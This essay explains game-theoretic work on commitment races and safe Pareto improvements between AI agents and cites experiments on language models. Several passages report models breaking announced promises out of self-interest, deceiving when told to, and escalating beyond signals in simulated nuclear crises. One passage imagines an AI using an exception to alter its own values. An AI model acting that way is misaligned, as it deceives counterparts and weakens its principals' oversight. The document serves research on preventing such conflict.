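This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each agent does best to bind itself if the other waits, and to wait if the other binds itself. A should bind itself if it thinks the chance that B will do so is below 20%, while B's threshold is 14.3%. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit, A expects 225 from binding and 204 from waiting, and B expects 150 from binding and 144 from waiting. They therefore both bind themselves and get nothing.

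Neither agent has miscalculated. DiGiovanni distinguishes the choice that is best given what an agent knows from the choice that turns out best. A breakdown always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but the risk may still have looked worthwhile to each of them beforehand.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the pressure on agents to commit before others do. An agent that cares only about future consequences will give in to a credible demand, so others gain by making such demands first. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. The order depends on what the agents know, not on clock time. An agent has moved first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash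 solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

A clever system might foresee this and choose a better commitment, but Kokotajlo argues that thinking takes time, during which the system may learn of the other's commitment and lose its chance to influence that commitment. Both systems would gain if both thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, could prove that it had done so, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He nonetheless says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

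*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, disputes that agents are under time pressure. According to the essay, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it examines the other's commitment. Two agents that do this should each ask for about half, and their commitments can limit the loss if their demands overlap slightly. For example, each side binds itself to take 51% of a pie and to destroy part of the other's share in proportion to the shortfall. Each ends up with 47%, which is far better than nothing. The writer later found a possible flaw. An agent might gain by making an exception for opponents that issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. If agents make such exceptions, issuing an ultimatum without much thought becomes advantageous again.

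The pie is also an easier case than the compute because each side can ask for half. No division of the compute is as obvious when A can get at most 300 and B is sure of at least 100 from any efficient deal.

### Looking at the other's program first

B could avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. If A has bound itself to 83.3 units, B accepts and gets 125. But if A's program can respond to whether B has read it, A has a reason to add a clause that demands all 100 units from any agent that has. Agents usually look because they intend to adapt, so A can expect B to accept. B then gets 100 instead of 125. A could get the same result without the clause by watching the server and committing to 100 units as soon as B has read it.

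Suppose B expects this treatment but doesn't know what A will demand from an agent that hasn't looked. B can look and get 100 for certain, or it can demand 44.4 units for its private project without looking, which is worth 166.7 if A accepts and 0 if A doesn't. The gamble is better if B thinks the probability that A will accept is above 60%. If looking were still worth 125, that threshold would be 75%. By demanding more from agents that look, A makes B more willing to commit without looking, which leads to incompatible demands.

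### Lowering the demand after a clash

B could instead write a program that first demands 44.4 units, checks whether this is compatible with A's demand, and lowers its own demand if it isn't. Against a fixed demand of 83.3 units, the program would demand the remaining 16.7 and B would get 125. But A can read this program too. Once A knows that B's program will lower its demand, A does best to demand all 100 units. B may therefore decide to leave the concession out.

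Flexible learning agents also got less than their rigid partners, but those partners had not chosen their demands in response to that flexibility. Here, A can see in the code that B is flexible before deciding how much to ask for.

DiGiovanni finds a similar weakness in a procedure in which both sides concede step by step until they agree. One agent may refuse to take part because it expects the other to open with a more aggressive demand once a breakdown is no longer a danger. The other could promise not to do this, but to make the promise credible it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the first agent had refused. That may be harder to verify than a promise about what it will actually do. Safe Pareto improvements try to make clashes less harmful without rewarding the side that demands more.

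### Relying on similar reasoning

If A and B ran exactly the same decision procedure on the same information, each could choose a fair demand and be confident that the other had chosen a compatible one. They wouldn't need to read each other's programs or make concessions. This idea is attractive for AI systems because copies of one model are far more alike than any two people.

DiGiovanni argues that capable agents won't necessarily be similar enough to make compatible demands. Even two agents that follow the same theory of rational choice may represent the negotiation differently, focus on different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations. The best way to bargain also depends on the other side, so an agent whose past partners mostly gave way will have learned different lessons from one whose partners held firm. Making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones prevents a breakdown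 only if the other side does the same and has a compatible idea of what is fair.

Work on focal points, solutions that stand out without discussion, supports this caution. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a unique focal point is guaranteed only under strong assumptions, including that the players judge salience in the same way and share conventions for breaking ties. However, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. Willingness to cooperate would remove the temptation to defect, but A and B would still have to agree on a number.

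### The dispute over equilibrium

Bargaining theory usually assumes that players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. The table of binding and waiting has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent binds itself and the other waits, so they don't clash. In the third, A binds itself with probability 1/7 and B with probability 1/5, so they clash about 3% of the time. If two agents both bind themselves because each puts the other's chance of doing so at 10%, they are not in equilibrium. If equilibrium is a good prediction for advanced AI, such clashes should be uncommon.

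Defenders of the assumption can argue that rational agents learn to predict each other by observing past behaviour and revising their beliefs. Game theorists have formal results in which this kind of learning leads to equilibrium. But past behaviour may be of little help in predicting the current negotiation. B based its earlier choices on beliefs it has since changed, and it may have made them when the stakes were lower and an outside authority enforced the rules.

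An agent that relies on its experience with one version of a model could badly misjudge the next one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% in the GPT-4o generation to 1.5% in the GPT-5 generation, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

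Agents might also predict each other by asking what they would do in the other's place. This assumes that only one choice is rational, but the game in the table has three equilibria, and the definition of rationality doesn't determine which one to choose. At best, agents may form groups whose members reason alike and can predict one another but not outsiders.

The evidence on whether players reach equilibrium varies by game. The students in Ohio often departed from the equilibrium prediction. Affonso found that language models came close to theoretical benchmarks in auctions and in competitive games such as matching pennies. But in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory predicts no cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most cases through the ninth round but never in the tenth.

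Commitments create a further problem of their own because an agent may not want accurate beliefs before it acts. If A learns that B has bound itself, A's best reply is to wait. The two are then in equilibrium, but A gets 166.7 instead of the 250 it might have won by committing without knowing what B had done. Standard arguments for equilibrium assume that players would want better information.

These replies show that equilibrium isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that breakdowns will be frequent. Without the equilibrium assumption, the prediction depends on the agents' beliefs about each other, which the model doesn't specify. If each agent put the other's chance of committing at 30% instead of 10%, for example, both would wait and do well. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of partners will accept a fair demand than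 an aggressive one. The disagreement is over how confident to be about the remaining cases.

### What the model leaves out

DiGiovanni lists the model's simplifications. Only two agents meet at a time, so they don't worry about their reputation with others. They have no private information, and they make only commitments that are fully credible. The model also leaves out the choices of the people who build the agents.

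Reputation could either reduce or increase the risk of incompatible demands. An agent that negotiates every week might hesitate to exploit partners that check its commitments before making their own, because future partners would stop checking. It might also refuse to back down so that nobody expects it to back down next time.

Unlike the best-known account of destructive conflict, the model leaves out private information. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement could spare both sides the losses, and one of his answers was private information. As DiGiovanni explains, both sides would be better off dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning than fighting, but one may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength and have no way to check. Better verification would help, and AI systems might be good at it.

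Verification doesn't help in the same way when the problem is incompatible commitments. A and B know each other's payoffs and the amount of compute, and neither can bluff about a commitment. They fail to agree because each chose its demand before knowing the other's. DiGiovanni expects real agents to have private information and imperfect credibility as well, but doesn't think this would change which remedies are most promising.

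Leaving out developers is a larger omission for anyone who wants to prevent the problem, because developers can shape how agents behave before the agents meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that aligning AI systems with their principals isn't enough to prevent bargaining failures between those systems. An agent that serves its principal perfectly may still take the gamble in the table. The organisation considers developers better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will come after them, though it doesn't regard success as certain.

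### How current models treat commitments

Experiments with current models have tested parts of this theory separately. To test whether language models can read strategic code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify. A 12% error rate would be serious for an agent about to make an irreversible commitment, and predicting how a program responds to a demand is probably harder than predicting whether it cooperates with a partner that always does.

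In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing the other's code. The programs read the opponent's code much more in the first round than in later rounds, when they relied more on the history of play. Agents instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. Both games were social dilemmas, so the agents didn't have to choose between efficient deals that the two sides ranked differently.

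Without binding code, models often don't do what they said they would. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce a non-binding action and then choose what to do, over ten rounds of six games. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 96.7% of cases in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and in 15.3% of cases in a game about joint effort. The rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had usually written the deviation into their private plans.

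Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that helped the whole group. In the restaurant game, Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. The more worrying result for negotiations came from mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared at once and lasted all ten rounds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that leading models readily broke public promises out of self-interest, in single-round games where the experimenters had assigned the promises.

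Some models reason about credibility when the stakes are high. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model. Claude built credibility by doing what it had signaled at low stakes, then went further than it had signaled once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini deliberately used a reputation for being unpredictable. Schelling described both strategies for people, and they worked through reputation rather than verifiable commitments.

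Formal contracts could bind agents that wouldn't otherwise keep their promises. *CoopEval* (2026) studied mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in four social dilemmas. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models in that study defected without such a mechanism, and contracts and mediation worked best. But in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made concessions by rule. They also left out useful contingencies and broke the contracts when doing so benefited them.

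The most relevant of these results for A and B comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which self-interested agents wrote contracts for a bargaining task. Across a range of models, the agents did poorly when the two sides' positions were asymmetric.

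## Agreements that limit the damage when demands clash

A and B both got 0 because they had bound themselves to incompatible demands, A to 83.3 units for the shared project and B to 44.4 for its private project. Before bargaining, they could have agreed on a fallback better than 0 in case their demands turned out to be incompatible. Each could still have made its original demand, so neither would have had to accept the other's idea of a fair deal.

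A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in a 2022 paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in a war. Both would avoid the damage of fighting. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

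An ordinary compromise can fail because its value to each side depends on what would have happened otherwise. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, both expect to do worse by agreeing to a coin toss to decide who swerves, even though the toss looks fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers might claim to expect the other to swerve even if they don't, to get better terms.

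### The definition

Let *p* be the pair of strategies that the agents would originally have used, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*) be agent *i*'s payoff from them. A change *f* turns *p* into a new pair, *f*(*p*). It is a safe Pareto improvement if

*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent *i* and every possible *p*,

and at least one agent does strictly better for at least one *p*. This definition comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, the 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé.

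The improvement is safe because it holds for every *p*. Any change that replaces only the clash is safe. If A and B instead agreed to put 70 units into the shared project whatever happened, A would get 210 and B 145. That is much better than a clash, but it isn't safe, because A would have received 250 if B had given way.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's version concerns principals who send representatives to play a game Γ. The principals don't know how the representatives will play, which the formula below writes as an unknown rule Π that assigns an outcome to any game. They look for a different game, Γˢ, such that

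*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal *i* and every possible Π,

where *u*ᵢ is the principal's true payoff. Two assumptions limit what Π can be. Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one becomes the other after renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs from *u*ᵢ to *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with *m*ᵢ positive.

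The principals of A and B could use this by arranging a fallback that is worth something to them, while instructing their agents to treat it as worth 0. The agents would then have as much reason to avoid a clash as before and would make the same demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the general idea as agents making conflict less harmful but committing to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before.

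### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy. If so, it works out what the two original strategies would do against each other. When the result is inefficient, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise the original result stands.

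DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two AI assistants that have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation programs, the assistants could make the same demands and then fall back on the third slot, which gives each principal 1, as much as giving in would have.

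A and B can do something similar. After a clash, they could give 55.6 units of compute to the shared project and 27.8 to B's private project, and leave 16.7 idle. A then gets 166.7 and B gets 125, the same as each would have got by fully conceding to the other's demand. This wastes a sixth of the compute, but without the fallback the clash would have wasted all of it.

A fallback can be better than the outcome it replaces and still be bad. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands but have each side try to take over without the device being used.

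### Surrogate goals

An agent can change what the other side threatens instead of changing what follows a clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose B can threaten to delete a valuable database that belongs to A's principal. The principal gives A an additional goal of preventing the deletion of a particular worthless file, so B can now threaten either one. B would lose 10 by deleting the database and 9 by deleting the file. If A is equally likely to give in to either threat, B does better to threaten the file. If A then refuses and B carries out the threat, A's principal loses nothing of value.

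With the surrogate goal, A should give in to threats against the file as readily as it would have to threats against the database, a condition DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. If A resisted threats to the file more, B would go back to threatening the database, and if A resisted them less, B would win more concessions than before. B may also doubt that A really cares about the file, so A has to make the surrogate threat even easier to carry out to compensate B for that risk. DiGiovanni describes the result as an approximate safe improvement, since B might raise its demands very slightly when threats become easier to carry out.

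### What the 2024 result guarantees

If renegotiation programs each propose a single fallback, they may propose different ones, leaving the clash unresolved. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program submit a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule known in advance picks a fallback that is in both. The rule never picks one if another fallback in the overlap would be better for both agents.

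Suppose A and B have ruled out all deals except those between their two demands, which give the shared project 55.6 to 83.3 units. A's worst efficient deal is then worth 166.7 to A, and B's is worth 125 to B. A adds to its set all the fallbacks that give B exactly 125 and A at least 166.7. B adds to its own set all the fallbacks that give A exactly 166.7 and B at least 125. The sets now overlap at 166.7 for A and 125 for B, so the agents get at least these amounts.

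A can safely make this offer because it gives B no more than B would get by accepting A's demand. Accepting a fallback worth 140 to B would be riskier, because B could then remove less favourable fallbacks from its set, and A might end up worse off.

Without the restriction to deals between the two demands, the theorem guarantees each agent only the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient deal. In the compute example, that is 0 for A and 100 for B, so A may gain nothing. DiGiovanni's agenda summarises the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands, but in this example that is true only when those demands are as extreme as possible. To secure 166.7 for A and 125 for B, the agents would first have to agree on which deals are reasonable enough to consider, although this is easier than agreeing on a single deal.

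The guarantee is worth more when a clash is destructive. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues describe two nations that have to divide a territory worth 100 and would each lose 50 in a war. The guarantee gives each nation at least the 0 it would get by conceding everything, so both avoid the loss from war.

The result depends on several conditions:

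- Both agents know every possible outcome and what it is worth to each side.
- They commit independently. Neither expects its own choice to influence the other's or treats it as evidence about the other's.
- Their commitments are fully credible. Each program can read the other's code and check how it would respond to different programs, and both programs finish running.
- Neither agent expects punishment for accepting more fallbacks. It believes the other program will respond at least as favourably as before.
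- When two programs offer an agent the same expected payoff, it chooses the one that accepts more fallbacks.
- The agents use the same rule to pick from the overlap. If they add options that are better for both than the current result, the rule must not leave either worse off.

The result doesn't require the agents to be in equilibrium or to predict each other's demands correctly. It covers the case that caused trouble for A and B, in which each commits because it wrongly expects the other to give way.

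### When agents prefer different improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that agents may have many safe improvements and may disagree about which to use. In the territorial dispute, one country might accept only a lottery whose odds reflect its military strength, while the other insists on equal odds. The countries then have to bargain over the odds, and if they fail to agree, they may still go to war.

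Submitting sets of fallbacks solves part of this problem, because the agents no longer have to name the same outcome and, under the conditions above, can count on the minimum. But they can still disagree about anything beyond it. In the compute example, the fallback leaves 16.7 units idle. If those units went to the shared project, A would get 216.7 and B 141.7. B would prefer to use them for its private project, which would give each agent 166.7.

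Macé and colleagues show that the theorem can't guarantee more than the minimum. If A is almost certain that B will offer A's favourite deal as a fallback, A does best to reject any other fallback that is better for B than the minimum. If B is just as certain that A will offer B's favourite deal, they don't reach the frontier, even though both are doing the best they can given their beliefs.

The agents might also disagree about the rule for picking from the overlap. Macé and colleagues reply that an agent can adapt to an unfavourable rule by submitting a narrower set, so it has no particular reason to prefer one rule to another. They consider this plausible but don't prove that agents will agree on a rule.

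### Whether a softer fallback raises demands

As with step-by-step concessions, agents may make higher demands once a breakdown costs them less. Recall the choice between binding oneself to a demand and waiting. If A and B replace the payoffs of 0 with the fallback, the table becomes

| | B binds itself | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 166.7, 125 | 250, 125 |
| **A waits** | 166.7, 166.7 | 208.3, 145.8 |

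With the fallback, an agent loses nothing by binding itself if the other does too, and it gains if the other waits. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will bind itself. Without the fallback, both would wait and get 208.3 and 145.8. With it, both bind themselves and get 166.7 and 125, so both are worse off. This is consistent with the definition, which compares outcomes with the original strategies held fixed. Here the agents chose different strategies because they expected a fallback.

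DiGiovanni discusses two restrictions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other agent had refused to take part. An agent that deals only with partners who meet this condition can't lose bargaining power by taking part. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other agent would refuse.

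If A and B in the table commit before either learns whether the other will take part, they satisfy participation independence, because a refusal would come too late to change their demands. But they committed only because they expected a fallback, which violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider this second restriction important, but that the precise argument for it is unclear.

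Either restriction requires one agent to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make verification easier, because the other side could just check that the agent has the new goal and makes its own decisions.

DiGiovanni also identifies two weaknesses in the 2024 result. First, an agent might bargain harder against a counterpart simply because it uses safe improvements, which would violate the assumption that agents don't expect punishment. Second, the program in the 2024 paper offers its fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed formally that it works.

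### Which default to compare with

Oesterheld has raised a problem with the original theory, which compares a safe improvement only with a default in which the principals tell their representatives to pursue the principals' true interests. A's principal could instead tell its agent to treat a clash as harmless, which would make the agent more stubborn and might win it 250 more often. Proving that the safe improvement is better than the default doesn't prove that it is better than this instruction.

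DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reply by dropping the special default. Their definition covers every program an agent might consider, including stubborn ones, and they show that the agent would do at least as well by adding the fallback to any of them. This answers the objection only when the conditions of their theorem hold. Oesterheld has suggested that an agent first adopt a surrogate goal and then choose its other commitments, which makes the order of commitments important.

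### Token games

Safe improvements that rely on altered instructions require each side to verify that the other's representative is following those instructions. This may be possible with software but is much harder when people make the decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) propose token games, which avoid this problem. The players first commit to translating each combination of otherwise meaningless moves into real actions. They then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, so anyone can check afterwards whether they kept their word.

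In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, two countries claim the disputed part of a seaway, each by naval occupation or by diplomatic announcement. If both send navies, each gets −10, and if both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. The countries could also claim the whole seaway. By default neither does, because a country that did so alone would face international outrage, but if both did, their total payoff could reach 7.

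The token game uses these otherwise unused outcomes to turn each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. A payoff of 5 stays the same, and a payoff of 0 rises to 2. If both countries make announcements, each gets 3.2 instead of 2. If both use their navies, the formula gives each −4, although the paper's table lists −5.5. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the countries should play it the same way, and no outcome is worse for either of them.

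A token game like this can't help A and B. Each agent's new payoff has to be a straight-line function of its old one. If either agent gives way, or both wait, they reach an efficient deal, so those payoffs must stay the same. A straight-line function that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so a clash would still give both agents 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) remove this obstacle by letting players transfer payoffs to each other, which makes sense for A and B if both count payoffs in the same currency. The largest possible total is 400, when all the compute goes to the shared project. Every outcome in the original table of binding and waiting totals less, and the agents can use the difference to turn each payoff *a* for A into 200 + 0.2*a* and each payoff *b* for B into 100 + 0.4*b*.

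| | B's token: bind | B's token: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A's token: bind** | 200, 100 | 250, 150 |
| **A's token: wait** | 233.3, 166.7 | 241.7, 158.3 |

Unless both play "bind", they put all 100 units into the shared project and A pays B between 50 and 66.7. If both play "bind", they use only 75 units and A pays B 25. No outcome is worse for either agent than in the original table, and a clash is much better. The incentives are the same, so the thresholds for binding stay at 20% for A and 14.3% for B. With the fallback of 166.7 and 125, an agent lost nothing by binding. Here the agents deliberately waste a quarter of the compute after a clash to keep clashes unattractive.

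Players can also sell an outsider a promise to pay the difference between the largest possible total payoff and the total from the outcome they reach. They divide the sale price equally. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a version of Chicken in which this promise is worth 24 if neither driver swerves and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks each driver has a one in six chance of not swerving should pay up to 2/3. The buyer must not be able to influence the players. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price.

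To find out how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. The table gives percentages of all the games.

| Method | Improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Altered instructions to representatives | 6.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
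| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 8.4 |

Payments make safe improvements far more common, but most of the added ones benefit only one player. Both players can gain in 13.3% of games with payments and 8.0% of games without them. In those cases, the players prefer different improvements 63% of the time with payments and 39% without, because payments give them something else to divide. Altered instructions rarely cause such disputes, but they seldom produce an improvement at all. These games have random payoffs, so the results are weak evidence of how often real negotiations would allow a safe improvement. Improvements are particularly hard to find using token games without payments in bargaining problems like that of A and B, where most outcomes are already efficient.

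### Early commitments and current models

A and B have to agree on a fallback or a token game before they irrevocably commit to conflicting demands. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without outside help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because earlier decisions by people or AI systems could rule those improvements out.

Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. This well-meant safety rule would then prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal to limit further damage. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. Developers would have to define it narrowly, since a system that could decide for itself when the exception applied might use it to justify other changes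 to its values.

Commitments can also remove the other side's reason to take part. An agent that has already made high demands may struggle to prove that it would have made them without the prospect of a fallback. The 2024 theorem assumes that agents commit independently, so it doesn't establish how serious this problem is. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one agent commits first, but says the details need checking. The timing objection is therefore the least settled of the four, and it affects the replies to the others.

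DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, fail to suggest such improvements when they would clearly help, or misunderstand how they work. So far, DiGiovanni has informally observed that models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these ideas, even when given substantial background material, though they are useful for some conceptual tasks. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, a guide to the planned tests, discusses which mistakes are clear enough to count as failures. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how far results from current models will apply to later ones.

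## Protocols and funding rules for mixed sets of projects

A safe Pareto improvement requires agents to make new commitments. Another approach leaves the agents as they are and changes the bargaining protocol, the rules for which deals they may propose and how they exchange offers. Companies that build their agents separately can agree on a protocol beforehand and still each choose their own agent's strategy.

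### Cooperating first and tossing a coin for the rest

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, designed protocols for agents whose goals partly conflict. In one example, two agents rearrange blocks in numbered slots. Both want to reverse a stack of two blocks, but one wants to move a third block to slot 1 and the other wants to move it to slot 3. Each agent values its complete goal at 12 operations, where an operation is picking up or putting down one block. An agent working alone would need 8 operations to reverse the stack and 2 to move the third block. Together they can reverse the stack with 2 operations each, because each can hold one of the blocks.

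Only one agent can get the third block where it wants it, so they toss a coin to decide which one. They still have to choose when to toss it.

| Deal | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, then the winner does all the work | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse the stack together, then toss the coin | 8 | −2 | 3 |

The paper gives 4 as the expected payoff of the second deal, but its own definition gives 3. The paper's figure leaves out the cost of the loser's work on the stack. An agent's expected payoff is *q*(*w* − *c*) − *k*, where *q* is its chance of winning the toss, *w* is the value of its goal, *c* is the cost of finishing alone after the toss, and *k* is the cost of its part of the joint work.

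Cooperating first can also make a deal possible where there was none. If each goal is worth only 8, the winner of an immediate toss has to spend 10 to gain 8, so neither agent would agree to the toss. If they reverse the stack together first, each expects a net gain of 1.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's protocols choose the deal with the highest Nash product. If the agents toss a coin immediately to decide who wins, the chosen coin is always fair, even if one agent cares far more about winning. The product contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one agent's chance of winning, and this factor is largest when *p* is one half. The total payoff would be higher if the agent with more to gain won.

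Joint work before the toss can change the odds. Suppose the first agent still values its goal at 12, but the second values its own at only 7. The Nash product is then highest when the second agent wins 60% of the time, which gives the first agent an expected gain of 2 and the second an expected gain of 1. The second agent gets better odds because it gains less from winning but still has to make up for the 2 units of effort it put into the stack.

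This gives agents a reason to understate how much they care. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show the same problem when the agents can achieve both goals, but one has to do 6 operations and the other only 2. If their goals are worth 3 and 6, the agent with the less valuable goal gets the easy role seven times out of eight. They compare strict and tolerant ways of treating the values agents declare, and find the strict one more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

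The protocols make several assumptions. Agents keep their public commitments, which matters because the loser has already done work without benefiting from it and has no further reason to cooperate. They can't pay each other, build a reputation, or make promises about future negotiations. They can all perform the same operations at the same cost. They care only about expected payoffs, so they would take a 51% chance of $100 over a certain $50, though a principal that depends on its project might prefer the certain $50.

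Risk matters even when the agents could achieve both goals. In another example, achieving both takes each agent 24 operations on average, and each goal is worth 26, so each agent gains 2. The agents can instead do only the work they both want, which takes 4 operations each, and toss a coin for the rest. The winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, so each agent's expected gain is 4. The protocol therefore selects the gamble, and one principal's goal is not achieved even though both could have been. Achieving both goals is the better plan once each is worth more than 30.

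Goals in this model are all or nothing, so the loser gets no benefit from the reversed stack. A shared project is usually more favourable to the loser. If two companies clean a dataset together and then toss a coin for the only available training run, the loser still has the clean data.

The agents can also agree to cooperate after the toss. Suppose each wants to reverse a different stack and leave the other's stack alone, and each goal is worth 10 units of work to the agent that wants it. A winner working alone does 8 units of work, so each agent's expected gain from a fair toss is 1. If the loser has to help, each does 2 units whoever wins, and each agent's expected gain rises to 3.

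### Reaching the largest total through trade

If agents can pay each other, they may not need a lottery. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) studies agents that start with some indivisible items and trade them. A deal can involve any number of agents and items, and side payments compensate those who would otherwise lose. Agents accept a deal only if it leaves them better off after the payments.

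A deal that leaves everyone involved better off after payments always raises the sum of the agents' payoffs, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if a change raises the sum, the agents can use payments to divide the increase equally, so everyone gains. Trading must eventually stop, because each deal raises the total and there are only finitely many ways to allocate the items. It can stop only at the largest possible total, whatever deals the agents made earlier, because at any lower total another acceptable deal exists.

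A and B from the compute example can do the same if they count payoffs in one currency. Suppose they agree to split the compute equally between the shared project and B's private project, which gives A 150 and B 175. Moving the other 50 units to the shared project gains A 150 and costs B 75, so both benefit if A pays B between 75 and 150. If they divide the net gain of 75 equally, A ends up with 187.5 and B with 212.5. If they had gone straight from no deal to the shared project and divided that gain equally, each would have got 200. The total is 400 either way, but B does better by making the smaller agreement first. Endriss and colleagues leave open how agents settle on a payment. They also warn that an agent may understate its interest to get a better price, which can prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone.

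Simple trades are not always enough. In an example from the paper, agent 1 holds two items.

| Items held | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first item only | 2 | 3 |
| second item only | 3 | 3 |
| both items | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 would lose at least 4 by giving up one item, and agent 2 would gain only 3, so they can't agree on a price. Both items together are worth 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2, so a sale at 7.5 benefits both. A protocol that allowed only one item per trade would prevent this sale.

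The same can happen with deals of any size. Endriss and colleagues prove that for every deal that doesn't split into separate deals between different groups, some set of preferences makes that deal necessary. They choose preferences under which the current allocation has the second-highest total value and the allocation after the deal has the highest. Every other trade would then lower the total or leave it unchanged, so the agents must make this deal in one step. This holds even if agents only distinguish good bundles from bad ones. But if the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, trading one item at a time is enough. Whenever the total could be higher, some item belongs to an agent that values it less than another agent does, and the two can trade it.

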